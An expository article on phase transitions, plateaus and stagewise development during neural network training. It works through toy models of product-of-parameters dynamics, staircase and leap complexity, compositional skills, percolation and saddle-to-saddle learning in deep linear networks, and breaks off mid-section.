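# Phase transitions and stagewise development during neural network training

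## Training curves and the kinds of sudden change

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers in small steps until the function performs some task well, such as labelling images or continuing a text. Improvement is often uneven. A network may show no sign of a skill for most of a training run and then acquire it within a short part of the run. Researchers often call this a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as water freezing. In machine learning, the term is used for at least six different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

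### Loss, checkpoints and attention

The number that training reduces is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that really came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small corrections. At each step the training program computes the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and moves the parameters a little way downhill:

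w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

Here w stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Many training runs use Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter separately.

A training run's random seed determines choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. A sudden change in one run may therefore not appear in a run with a different seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, cites work in which capabilities generally emerged at similar points across seeds, although some runs differed substantially.

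During a run, researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and measure each one afterwards. A training curve plots these measurements against the training step, and a plateau is a stretch where the curve barely moves. An older literature, reviewed in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), instead puts the number of training examples on the horizontal axis, and each point comes from a separate model that has finished training. A jump in such a curve doesn't directly show what happens inside a single run.

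Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token and updates it through a series of layers. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every position a score, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The weights usually come from the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Attention makes in-context learning possible, which means improving predictions from information in the prompt without changing the parameters. For example, a model can predict an unusual surname more easily after it has appeared once in a document.

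### Jumps in scores, curves and model sizes

Some jumps come from the scoring. For example, on a multiple-choice question, the model's probability for the right answer might climb steadily from 0.20 to 0.40 while its probability for the most likely wrong answer falls steadily from 0.35 to 0.25. The two cross halfway through, and the score on that question goes from zero to one, even though neither probability changed any faster at that point. Such a threshold crossing is a jump in a score whose underlying quantity changes gradually. Plotting the probability itself at the same checkpoints shows whether a jump is of this kind. According to Barez and colleagues, the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden ability but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures.

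A continuous measure can rise fast and still be continuous. The standard example is the logistic curve, which solves the equation

dx/dt = r x (1 − x)

so that growth is proportional both to what is already there and to what is still missing. It starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, in the shape of an S. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/r units of time, so a large r makes a steep curve, but the width never reaches zero. Saving checkpoints ten times as often turns the apparent cliff into a slope with points all the way along it. (A falling loss gives the same shape upside down.)

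An S-shaped curve can have more than one cause. One possible cause is escape from a saddle, a parameter setting where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, like the top of a mountain pass. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle because its steps are proportional to the slope. A small displacement δ₀ along the downhill direction grows roughly as δ₀e^(κt), where κ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards, so it takes time (1/κ) ln(d/δ₀) to reach a fixed distance d. If this is the cause, starting ten times closer to the saddle should lengthen the plateau by 2.3/κ without changing the shape of the drop. Measurements on the plateau should also show a very small gradient and at least one direction of downward curvature. If the gradient stays large while the loss stays flat, the plateau has another cause, perhaps noise or steps that are too long.

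Other jumps appear only when researchers compare models of different sizes, so each point on the curve is a different network. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats a common description of these "emergent abilities", in which performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, distinguish training time, amount of data and model size, and a new skill can appear suddenly as any of the three increases. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) likewise defines a capability as emergent with respect to data, compute or parameters.

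The full training curves of the small models help separate the effect of model size from the effect of training time. If a small model acquires the skill after longer training, then size changed only the speed of learning, and the jump between model sizes appeared because every run stopped at the same point. If the small model's curve stays flat however long it trains, size itself is a more likely cause of the jump.

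Bayesian statistics offers another notion of sudden change, in which learning does not follow a path through parameter space. Given n examples, a Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible parameter setting, and this distribution is called the posterior. When n is small, most of the posterior probability may be on a crude solution that very many parameter settings implement. As n grows, that solution's errors count more heavily against it, and around some value of n most of the probability can shift to a more accurate and more complex solution. Researchers can observe this shift by sampling parameter settings from the posterior at several values of n and counting how many implement each solution. The training curve of a single run cannot show it because the horizontal axis is training time rather than n.

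### Phase transitions in the strict sense

Physicists ask for more than a fast change. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give the definitions in a form that fits neural networks. A control parameter is whatever the experimenter varies, such as temperature for water or the number of training examples for a network. An order parameter, m, is a summary quantity whose value tells which phase the system is in. The probability of finding the system at a given m has the form

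p(m) ∝ exp[−Λ s(m)]

where s(m) acts as a cost for each value of m and Λ grows with the size of the system. As Λ increases, the distribution collapses onto the value of m with the lowest cost, and random fluctuations around it shrink as 1/√Λ. A phase transition happens where the position of that lowest point changes non-smoothly as the control parameter varies. In any finite system the change is smooth; a true discontinuity exists only in the limit of infinite size.

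Two simple cost functions show the main types. In the first,

s(m) = (r/2) m² + (u/4) m⁴, with u > 0,

the coefficient r depends on the control parameter. While r is positive, the lowest point is m = 0. Once r turns negative, the lowest points are m = ±√(−r/u). The order parameter leaves zero continuously, but with a kink, and this is a second-order transition. Just before it the valley at zero becomes very flat, so m fluctuates more and more widely, which gives an observer some warning.

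Adding another term gives a first-order transition:

s(m) = (r/2) m² − (w/4) m⁴ + (v/6) m⁶, with w and v > 0.

Now a pair of outer valleys can form while the one at zero still exists. The outer valleys become as deep as the central one when r = 3w²/(16v), where the lowest point jumps from m = 0 to |m| = √(3w/(4v)). Since r is still positive there, m = 0 remains a valley with a barrier around it, and a system can stay in it after the outer valleys have become deeper. Raising and then lowering the control parameter may therefore produce the jump at two different values, an effect called hysteresis.

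Barriers and hysteresis are signs of a first-order transition. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) derives both for deep linear networks trained with a penalty on large parameters. These are simplified networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. With more than two hidden layers, the network learns features of the data from strongest to weakest, each through a first-order transition. Noise from small batches or a finite learning rate can carry the network over a barrier, but this is rare.

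In physics, a crossover is a fast change that stays smooth even in the infinite limit. On a single plot, it can look identical to a phase transition. To tell them apart, researchers can repeat the experiment at larger and larger sizes and check whether the change keeps narrowing, a technique called finite-size scaling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, includes this technique among its tools for analysing emergence. Realistic networks may never come close to the infinite limit. *The Shape of Learning Curves* cites two theorists, Sompolinsky and Opper, who expected the sharp transitions of theory to be more gradual in real-world settings.

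### Cases that strain the definitions

Lavie and colleagues trained a single layer of attention to copy, at every position, the token one place earlier. They tracked two order parameters, one for attention spread evenly over the whole sequence and one for attention to the token the task requires. They compared softmax attention with linear attention, a simplified version that uses the scores directly as weights.

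The linear version changed twice as the number of training sequences grew. At 20 sequences it did not use the context, and at 100 it attended to all tokens equally. The copying pattern began to show at around 300 and was sharp by 800. Both changes lowered the loss, but only the first was a phase transition, of second order. It broke a symmetry of the problem, in which flipping the signs of both order parameters leaves the cost function unchanged. That symmetry was already broken when copying developed, and the second change was a crossover. In the softmax version, which changes one component of the architecture, Lavie and colleagues instead found a single first-order transition near 300 sequences, where the copying pattern appeared at nearly full strength and the loss dropped abruptly.

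Knowing how long each change takes would not have been enough to identify its type. Earlier work on a simplified linear transformer derived two stages in the formation of an induction head (a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it). One stage's duration is proportional to the sequence length, and the other's to its square. But a crossover can have an equally precise timescale, as Lavie and colleagues point out.

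They also conclude that copying in softmax attention arrives with no precursor signal, and so cannot be predicted from observable quantities. But the jump they describe occurs as the amount of training data varies, with a separate network for each amount. Within one run, gradient descent moves the parameters in small steps, so an order parameter that depends smoothly on them has to pass through the values in between. The jump across data amounts doesn't settle whether those values give a useful warning during training.

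*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports a second-order transition early in training, in the pattern of correlations between neurons. The evidence looks like a textbook case, in that the measured quantities change smoothly, their derivatives jump, and the susceptibility, a measure of how strongly the system responds or fluctuates, peaks at the same point. But the effect gradually diminishes in larger models, whereas a strict phase transition should become sharper with size. Perhaps the number of neurons is the wrong measure of size here (in the theory of Lavie and colleagues, the quantity that has to grow is the sequence length times a scaling factor), but without an alternative limit in which the change does sharpen, the evidence is not enough to call the transition second-order.

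*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) uses the term "phase transition" in the loosest sense. It counts the times when the separation between image classes changes enough from one epoch (a pass through the data) to the next, and compares that count with final accuracy in ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks. The count may well be a useful predictor, but its definition does not involve a mathematical limit, and measuring at a different interval could give a different count for the same run.

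### What the axes do to a curve

How sudden a change looks depends on the horizontal axis. Many published training curves use a logarithmic axis, on which each factor of ten takes up the same width. If the axis runs from step 1 to step 100,000, a change that begins at step 50,000 and ends at step 100,000 fills only 6% of the width. It looks abrupt, although it took half of the run. A change from step 10 to step 20 is equally wide, because it also spans a factor of two, but it took only a ten-thousandth of the run.

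A logarithmic time axis can also create an apparent plateau. Suppose a score follows 1 − e^(−t/τ), with τ equal to 10,000 steps. The score improves fastest at the first step and slows from then on, so a linear axis shows no initial plateau. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000 steps, the score appears to follow a delayed S-curve because it stays below 10% for the first 60% of the width, then climbs from 10% to 90% over about the next 27%.

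The caution applies to well-known results. Plots of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and handles new examples only much later, usually have a logarithmic axis. According to Barez and colleagues, induction heads in one influential set of experiments formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which is also a factor of two.

Both axes are valid. Equal steps suit someone who wants to know how much computation or warning time a change takes up, while equal ratios suit a process that slows down as it goes. But anyone who calls a change sudden should specify the axis, and ideally show that the change is also sudden on others. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) did this for masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. The study checked whether the optimiser had started taking longer steps at the time of the drop, which would have fitted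 ordinary learning into fewer steps. The step size was shrinking steadily by then, since warm-up had ended at step 10,000, well before the drop. The study also replotted the curve against the parameters' distance from their starting point, their overall magnitude, and the approximate length of the path they had travelled. The drop was abrupt on every axis, which makes an artefact of step size unlikely, although a steep S-curve would pass the same test.

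The vertical axis matters as well. A smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nothing sudden happened, because an average can hide a sudden change. If a skill affects one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.002. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory of such changes, has pointed out that a circuit inside the network can form suddenly with little effect on the overall loss, because that loss averages over many thousands of subtasks and the circuit may serve only one of them.

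### The dispute over the term

These ambiguities became public in 2023 with *Announcing Timaeus*, which introduced a new AI safety research organisation. Timaeus planned to study how structure forms in networks during training, based on the idea that "phase transitions organize learning". It hoped that locating these transitions would help prevent dangerous capabilities from developing, but conceded in the announcement that nobody yet knew how common the transitions were.

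One reader raised a more fundamental objection. The reader wrote that realistic networks clearly produce S-shaped loss curves, but knew of none that was clearly a phase transition as physicists use the term. The main example was the formation of attention heads resembling induction heads. The reader thought this probably gave an S-shaped curve in at least some cases, but for the simpler reason that such a head has several parts, and none of them helps much until the others work. That explanation doesn't require an energy function whose lowest point moves from one place to another.

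Murfet, who had set up the research agenda behind Timaeus, replied by distinguishing two meanings of "phase transition". A Bayesian phase transition is a shift in the posterior as the number of examples grows. It is a first-order transition in the physicist's sense if we treat the posterior as a distribution over energies. A dynamical phase transition is the familiar drop between plateaus. He knew of no agreed formal definition for the dynamical kind, but suggested that one occurs when the path of SGD, after being strongly influenced by one critical point of the loss (a place where the gradient is zero) for a while, comes under the influence of another.

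A sudden drop in loss during training need not correspond to a Bayesian phase transition. Murfet proposed that the same critical points govern both, so a drop may have a Bayesian transition "standing behind it". He argued that, with enough data, the only real requirement is that the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity, be higher after the drop than before. A solution with both lower loss and lower complexity would tend to dominate the posterior from the beginning, leaving no point at which the posterior shifts from one solution to the other. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) looked for Bayesian counterparts to training drops in a tiny network that represents six features in two dimensions, and found evidence for several.

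Murfet partly answered the objection by defining "phase transition" precisely in each of two settings and giving a measurable condition that connects them. This does not show that the S-curves of realistic networks are phase transitions in the physicist's sense, and Murfet did not claim that it did. He thought Bayesian transitions outside toy models were not yet established, though one could be reasonably confident that they exist. The critic accepted that the toy examples of S-curves were dynamical transitions under Murfet's definition, and asked anyone using the term "phase transition" to say whether they mean the shape of a curve or a mechanism, since a mechanism needs separate evidence.

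Papers since then have used "phase transition" in different ways. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats the caution that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, so the term is a metaphor for a change of regime. Barez and colleagues use it broadly for qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the shifts are discontinuous or simultaneous. A later paper from the Timaeus programme, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), uses "stagewise development" in its title instead.

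The word "transition" on its own means any change that is rapid compared with the training before and after it, whatever its cause. A stage is the period between two transitions, with its own behaviour or internal structure. Calling a change a transition still requires stating the measure and the time axis. Further evidence is needed to show whether a saddle, a barrier or a scoring rule caused it.

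## Why products of parameters make learning slow and then sudden

The simplest model whose training loss plateaus and then drops suddenly has only two parameters. It multiplies them, and training has to bring the product to a target value. If both parameters start near zero, each changes slowly because its gradient is proportional to the other. Attention has a similar structure, and so do some tasks that combine several inputs or skills.

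### Two factors

Call the parameters a and b, their product u = ab and the target s, a positive number. The loss is L = ½(s − ab)². When the learning rate is small, gradient descent stays close to a continuous path, known as gradient flow, along which each parameter changes at a rate equal to minus its slope:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

One unit of time is 1/η training steps, or 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The remaining error, s − ab, is largest at the start, but the other parameter multiplies it and is still tiny. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b start equal they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

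du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, with the solution

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)]

The product reaches half its target at t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). If s = 1 and both parameters start at 0.001, then u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and the product reaches the halfway point at t = 6.9. At t = 5 the product is only about 0.02, and the loss has fallen by 4%. The climb from 10% to 90% of the target takes 2.2 units of time.

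*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived this equation for linear networks with one hidden layer. In the equation, a is the strength of the connection from an input pattern to the hidden layer, b is the strength of the connection from the hidden layer to the output, and s measures how strongly the input pattern predicts the output. In a network with many such components, each has its own learning curve, and the wait before the curve rises is roughly proportional to 1/s. The exact curves were close to simulations that began from small random parameters. A network with nonlinear units also followed them on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues expected that agreement to depend on the problem.

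The plateau in this model comes from a saddle at a = b = 0, where the loss curves downwards along a = b and upwards along a = −b. Near the saddle, a + b grows exponentially at rate s, so making both starting values ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by about 2.3/s. Parameters that start at exactly opposite values converge to the saddle and stay there.

### One factor and three

With a single parameter w in place of the product, gradient flow gives dw/dt = s − w, so learning is fastest at the start. For s = 1, w gets halfway to s after 0.7 units of time and climbs from 10% to 90% in 2.2 units, the same as the product. Multiplying two parameters therefore adds a delay before the rise but doesn't make the rise faster. The rise looks sudden compared with the delay.

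A third factor makes the wait much longer. If u = abc and all three factors start equal, each obeys da/dt = a²(s − a³), and therefore

du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u)

While a is small, this is close to da/dt = sa², whose solution satisfies 1/a₀ − 1/a = st. So a takes about 1/(s a₀) units of time to grow from a₀ to near 1. The table compares the three cases for s = 1 and the same starting product, 10⁻⁶.

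| Number of factors | Starting value of each | Time to half the target | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99 | 2.0 |

The starting values also matter more with three factors. Dividing each starting value by ten adds 2.3 units of time to the wait with two factors, but multiplies the wait by ten with three. This is because each factor's gradient now contains the product of two small numbers, so the loss surface is flat to second order at the origin and the factors no longer grow exponentially as they leave it.

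Saxe and colleagues' general equation for D equal factors is du/dt = D u^(2−2/D)(s − u). The delay from extra layers is inversely proportional to the starting product, so they concluded that a large starting product is crucial for training deep networks quickly.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head is useful only if it looks at the right token and does something useful with what it finds there. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reduced this to two coupled equations. In their task, a sequence contains T random vectors with d components each, and the model must output a fixed linear transformation of the last vector. The toy model has one attention score per position and one output matrix. Its training depends on two numbers, the alignment w of the output matrix with the correct transformation and the advantage Δ of the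 last position's score over the others. Both start at zero, with attention spread evenly, and early in training they follow

dw/dt = (1 + Δ)/(T√d)

dΔ/dt = w/(T√d)

The output matrix gets a weak signal from the beginning, because even uniform attention gives the relevant token a weight of 1/T. The attention scores get no signal until w has moved away from zero, because attending more to the relevant token doesn't reduce the loss while w is zero. The early solution is w = sinh(t/(T√d)) and Δ = cosh(t/(T√d)) − 1. At first, w grows in proportion to time and Δ in proportion to time squared, and then both speed up together. With 512 tokens of 64 components, the timescale T√d is 4,096 units. In simulations of the toy model, the plateau's length was almost proportional to T√d, and small transformers showed similar plateaus with different exponents.

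*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* finds the same order in another recall task. In the 2024 analysis of that task, the value matrix, which determines what a head copies, learns while attention is still close to uniform.

This account predicts that attention should fail if something blocks the other factor. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time, to copy their input. In one version, every input was a reordering of the same 40 words, so the model could not learn which input word matched which output word from how often words occurred together. Some of the 20 training runs failed to learn the task. When each input instead contained 40 words drawn from a list of 60, every run succeeded. The model could express the solution in both versions,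 so the failures came from how the model learned.

Real attention heads usually contain a further product, because their scores come from multiplying a query matrix by a key matrix. Both matrices usually start small. The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues leaves out this product by treating the scores as parameters. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a comparison in which merging the two matrices into one gave markedly different learning trajectories. The three-factor calculation suggests why merging them could matter, although real heads don't start with equal factors.

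### Targets that give no early clue

The target itself can also cause a long wait. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies a learner that has to find one unknown direction in N dimensions. Let m be the correlation between the learner's current guess and the true direction. For a random initial guess, m is about 1/√N, or about 0.001 in a million dimensions.

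Suppose the expected loss depends only on the correlation m. The information exponent k is the order of the lowest-order derivative of this loss that is nonzero at m = 0. If k = 1, the loss already slopes downhill at m = 0. If k = 2, the slope there is zero but the curvature is not. While m is small, it grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1). This matches the early growth of each factor in a product of two factors when k = 2, and of three factors when k = 3.

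In real training, noise from individual examples also moves m, so the learning rate has to be small enough for the noise to average out. Taking this into account, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that SGD that uses each example once needs on the order of N examples for k = 1 and, up to logarithmic factors, N for k = 2 and N^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. For k ≥ 2, SGD uses nearly all the examples in a search phase, while m stays close to zero. The final descent needs only about N examples for any k.

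Two similar functions show how much the exponent can matter. The output is f(z), where z is the input's component along the unknown direction and follows a standard normal distribution. For f(z) = z³ the exponent is 1, because z³ is correlated with z. For f(z) = z³ − 3z it is 3, because subtracting 3z removes that correlation and the quadratic part is also zero. With N = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues found that SGD stayed in the search phase on the second function for most of a run of 90 million examples. It converged quickly when they started it at a correlation of 0.5 with the unknown direction.

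### Staircases and leaps

The information exponent describes the wait at the start of training. Targets with several parts can have later waits too, and learning one part may shorten the wait for the next. A Boolean example shows how. Let each input have d = 100 entries, each +1 or −1 at random, and compare two targets:

lone product: x₁x₂x₃

staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

As an example, one hidden unit σ(w·x) has small weights of about 1/√d = 0.1. For simplicity, we assume that the first few derivatives of σ at zero equal 1 and that the output weight is fixed at 1. While the network's output is still negligible, the push on weight wᵢ is the average of target × xᵢ × σ′(w·x).

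For the lone product, the push on w₁ is about w₂w₃, which has size 0.01, and the pushes on the other two relevant weights have the same form, as in the three-factor problem. Each example adds noise of order 1, so a push of 0.01 can be distinguished from the noise only after about d² = 10,000 examples.

The staircase is easier to learn, even though it is the more complicated function. Its x₁ term gives w₁ a push of about 1 from the first step. The term x₁x₂ adds w₁ to the push on w₂, so w₂ can grow quickly once w₁ has grown. The push on w₃ includes w₁w₂, which becomes large after both weights have grown.

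Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, showed the contrast in a realistic architecture. They used 30 inputs and a five-layer ResNet with the same settings for both targets. The network learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, picking up its terms in order of increasing length. On the lone product of ten inputs it made no meaningful progress. (A lone product of this kind is also known as a sparse parity, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which the signal for it grew gradually inside a network while the loss curve stayed flat.)

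The steps don't have to form a single chain. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that wide two-layer networks can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The condition is also sufficient, apart from rare exceptions. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ satisfies it, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because its last term adds two new variables.

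Leap complexity extends this idea to larger steps. For any ordering of the target's terms, consider the largest number of new variables that a single term adds. The leap is the smallest value of this maximum over all orderings. The staircase above has leap 1, the lone product has leap 3, and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has leap 4.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjectured that a target of leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps of one-pass SGD, or about d steps if L is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adding the term x₁x₂ to x₁x₂x₃x₄ would then reduce the scaling from d³ to d. They proved a version for certain polynomials of normally distributed inputs, using modified training that fits the two layers one after the other. They did not prove the Boolean version, but it was consistent with an experiment in which the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and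 14 variables. The network learned the terms in order, with a plateau before each of the larger leaps. Reusing examples may reduce the number required, so the conjectured scaling is not a general limit on data.

### Skills that need other skills

In the examples so far, one small parameter weakens the gradient of another. A combined skill can also have a delayed S-curve when the model learns its parts independently, because the skill needs all of them. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed one object with a shape (circle or triangle), a colour (red or blue) and a size (large or small), and the model received these properties as a three-digit code. It trained on 5,000 images from four of the eight combinations, a base combination and the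 three that differ from it in one digit, and was then asked to generate the other four.

The model learned the training combinations first, then those that differed from them in one attribute. The small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two attributes, came last. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by epoch 4, but it didn't make this triangle blue until about epoch 40. Okawa and colleagues measured accuracy by training three classifiers to recognise shape, colour and size and multiplying the probabilities they gave to the correct values. This product rose suddenly, while an additive score based on the same classifiers rose smoothly. The separate curves showed that colour had kept the product low.

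Part of the jump therefore comes from the scoring. If the three probabilities are all 0.5, their average is 0.5 but their product is 0.125. The late change in colour is still visible in the images, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole jump. In a test on photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, accuracy mostly rose in the expected order, but one combination outside the training set improved before the training combinations did. Okawa and colleagues attributed this to the unequal numbers of men and women in the data.

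Their simple model of the effect has n basic skills, each with probability p of being learned at every step. The chance that all are in place after t steps is

P = [1 − (1 − p)^t]ⁿ

With p = 0.01, a single skill reaches a 50% chance after 69 steps, and a combination of ten reaches it after 269. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 219 steps for one skill and 296 for ten. The learning of larger combinations, which Okawa and colleagues describe as much sharper, is therefore sharper only relative to the wait before it. That wait grows only with the logarithm of n, far more slowly than the waits caused by weak gradients.

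### Facts that join into a cluster

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* studies a different kind of combination, in which many separately learned facts together support a general rule. Lubana and colleagues trained a small GPT-style transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, split evenly into ten classes. The language had a grammar and rules about which words could go together, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. The model had to generate sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words.

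The model picked up grammar first, within about 100 training iterations. At around 1,000 iterations, its accuracy on which subjects, verbs and objects fit together went from almost zero to perfect, just as its grammatical accuracy first reached its maximum. Soon afterwards, it suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences and building them from given words. Much later, it scored 30–35% on rules about which descriptions fit which entities. Memorising the pairs in its training data would have given at most about 20%, so it had begun to generalise to pairs it had not seen.

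To explain this last change, Lubana and colleagues used percolation theory, which describes when random links join scattered points into one large cluster. They link an entity to a property whenever the two appear together in training. If "man" and "lawyer" share one property, a model could infer that they share others. When there are few links, the model can make such inferences only within small, separate clusters. A large cluster forms once the number of links passes about √(EK), for E entities and K properties. For one class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, this threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible links. In an infinitely large graph, the formation of the large cluster is a second-order phase transition in the strict sense.

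The theory predicts that the change comes later in proportion to √K, and experiments with different numbers of properties agreed for the rules about descriptions. But in unscrambling, the change came later in proportion to K^1.5, which Lubana and colleagues could not explain. The agreement for descriptions supports percolation as an account of when generalisation begins, but not of a sudden rise afterwards. After the threshold, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of iterations, so each iteration improved it by less and less.

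### When the wait disappears

In the two-factor model, a larger starting product is enough to remove the plateau. With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.1, the product reaches 0.5, half its target, after 1.1 units of time. If the product starts at 0.5 or above, progress is fastest at the first step and then slows.

Only one factor needs to start large for learning to be fast from the start. If a = 10 and b = 0, the product starts at zero, but b has a strong gradient immediately and needs to move only to 0.1. Meanwhile, a changes by about 0.0005, so the model behaves like one with a single parameter. It reaches half its target after 0.007 units of time, about a thousand times sooner than from the small equal start. Part of this gain disappears in practice, because the loss is about 50 times more sharply curved at this solution, which requires smaller steps.

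Very wide networks with suitable scaling can behave this way throughout training, which researchers call lazy training. Each parameter moves so little that the output is nearly a linear function of the changes. Gradients no longer depend on other parameters having grown first, so each component of the error shrinks fastest at the start, even if some components shrink very slowly. But the network can't use a staircase. Abbe and colleagues showed in 2022 that linear methods, including the neural tangent kernel that describes lazy training, need on the order of d³ examples to learn either x₁x₂x₃ or x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

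The optimiser also affects the speed of learning. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which partly cancels the effect of a small gradient. In the two-factor model without noise, steps of constant size would take both parameters from 0.001 to the half-way point in about 0.7 units instead of 6.9. Zucchet and colleagues found that their transformers learned substantially more slowly with SGD than with Adam. But the plateau remained under Adam, perhaps because rescaling a noisy gradient enlarges the noise along with the signal.

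The slow-then-sudden pattern is least visible in additive tasks, where the score is the average of many separate skills. Progress on one skill raises the score immediately, whether or not the others have been learned. Each skill may still have its own plateau and rise, but the average can hide them if the plateaus differ widely in length.

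## Learning one component at a time: saddle-to-saddle dynamics

When a network has to learn several components of different strengths, its loss can fall in steps, with a plateau before each drop. Deep linear networks show this most clearly. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x for an input x.

### Three components, three drops

Any matrix is a sum of components, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The strengths of these links are the matrix's singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning they are uncorrelated and vary equally. The target is then the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. If the network's components start out aligned with the target's, they don't interfere with each other, and each follows the two-factor equation of Saxe and colleagues. The target in that equation is now a singular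 value sᵢ, and the product is uᵢ, the network's current value for that component.

The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so learning component i lowers it by sᵢ²/2. The table gives the times for singular values of 3, 1 and 1/3, with every uᵢ starting at 10⁻⁶. The last two columns use the three-factor equation for a three-layer network.

| Singular value | Drop in loss | Half-way time, two layers | 10% to 90%, two layers | Half-way time, three layers | 10% to 90%, three layers |
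|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 99 | 2.0 |
| 1/3 | 0.06 | 19 | 6.6 | 296 | 8.7 |

With two layers, the loss starts at 5.06, drops to about 0.56, then to about 0.06, and finally approaches zero. A linear vertical axis would almost hide the last drop. Adding a third layer lengthens the waits, which makes the steps much more distinct.

During each plateau, the network is near a saddle point of the loss. After the first drop, it has the right value for the strongest component and nearly zero for the other two, so it is close to the best rank-one approximation to the target. As the second component grows, the network moves toward the best rank-two approximation. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

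### When the steps merge

Two steps look separate only if the time between them is longer than the rises themselves. In a two-layer network, components with similar singular values s and s − Δ reach their half-way points about (Δ/2s²) ln(s/u₀) apart, and each rise takes about 2.2/s. The steps are therefore distinct if

Δ/s > 4.4 / ln(s/u₀)

For s = 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, two singular values have to differ by about 32% for their drops in the loss to look separate. Values of 1 and 0.9 give halfway times of 6.9 and 7.6, which are so close that the two drops look like one. Starting from u₀ = 10⁻¹² reduces the required difference to 16%. A network with hundreds of components of similar strength can therefore have a smooth loss curve.

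Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, derived how these networks learn when the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow in proportion and the singular values fill a continuous range. When ρ, the squared size of the starting weights, is very small, the network at time t has learned the components with singular values above ln(1/ρ)/(2t) and almost nothing of the rest, unless it runs out of hidden units first. This threshold decreases continuously, so the loss falls without steps.

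In a network of fixed size, the steps become sharper as ρ shrinks, but they disappear if the size goes to infinity before ρ shrinks. A strict phase transition would instead become sharper as the size grows.

### Proofs and conjectures

Mathematicians have proved that two-layer linear networks pass through the whole sequence of saddles during training, under restrictive conditions. The version in Martin and colleagues' paper assumes whitened inputs and an initialization in which one layer is zero and the other is a small random matrix with orthogonal columns of equal length.

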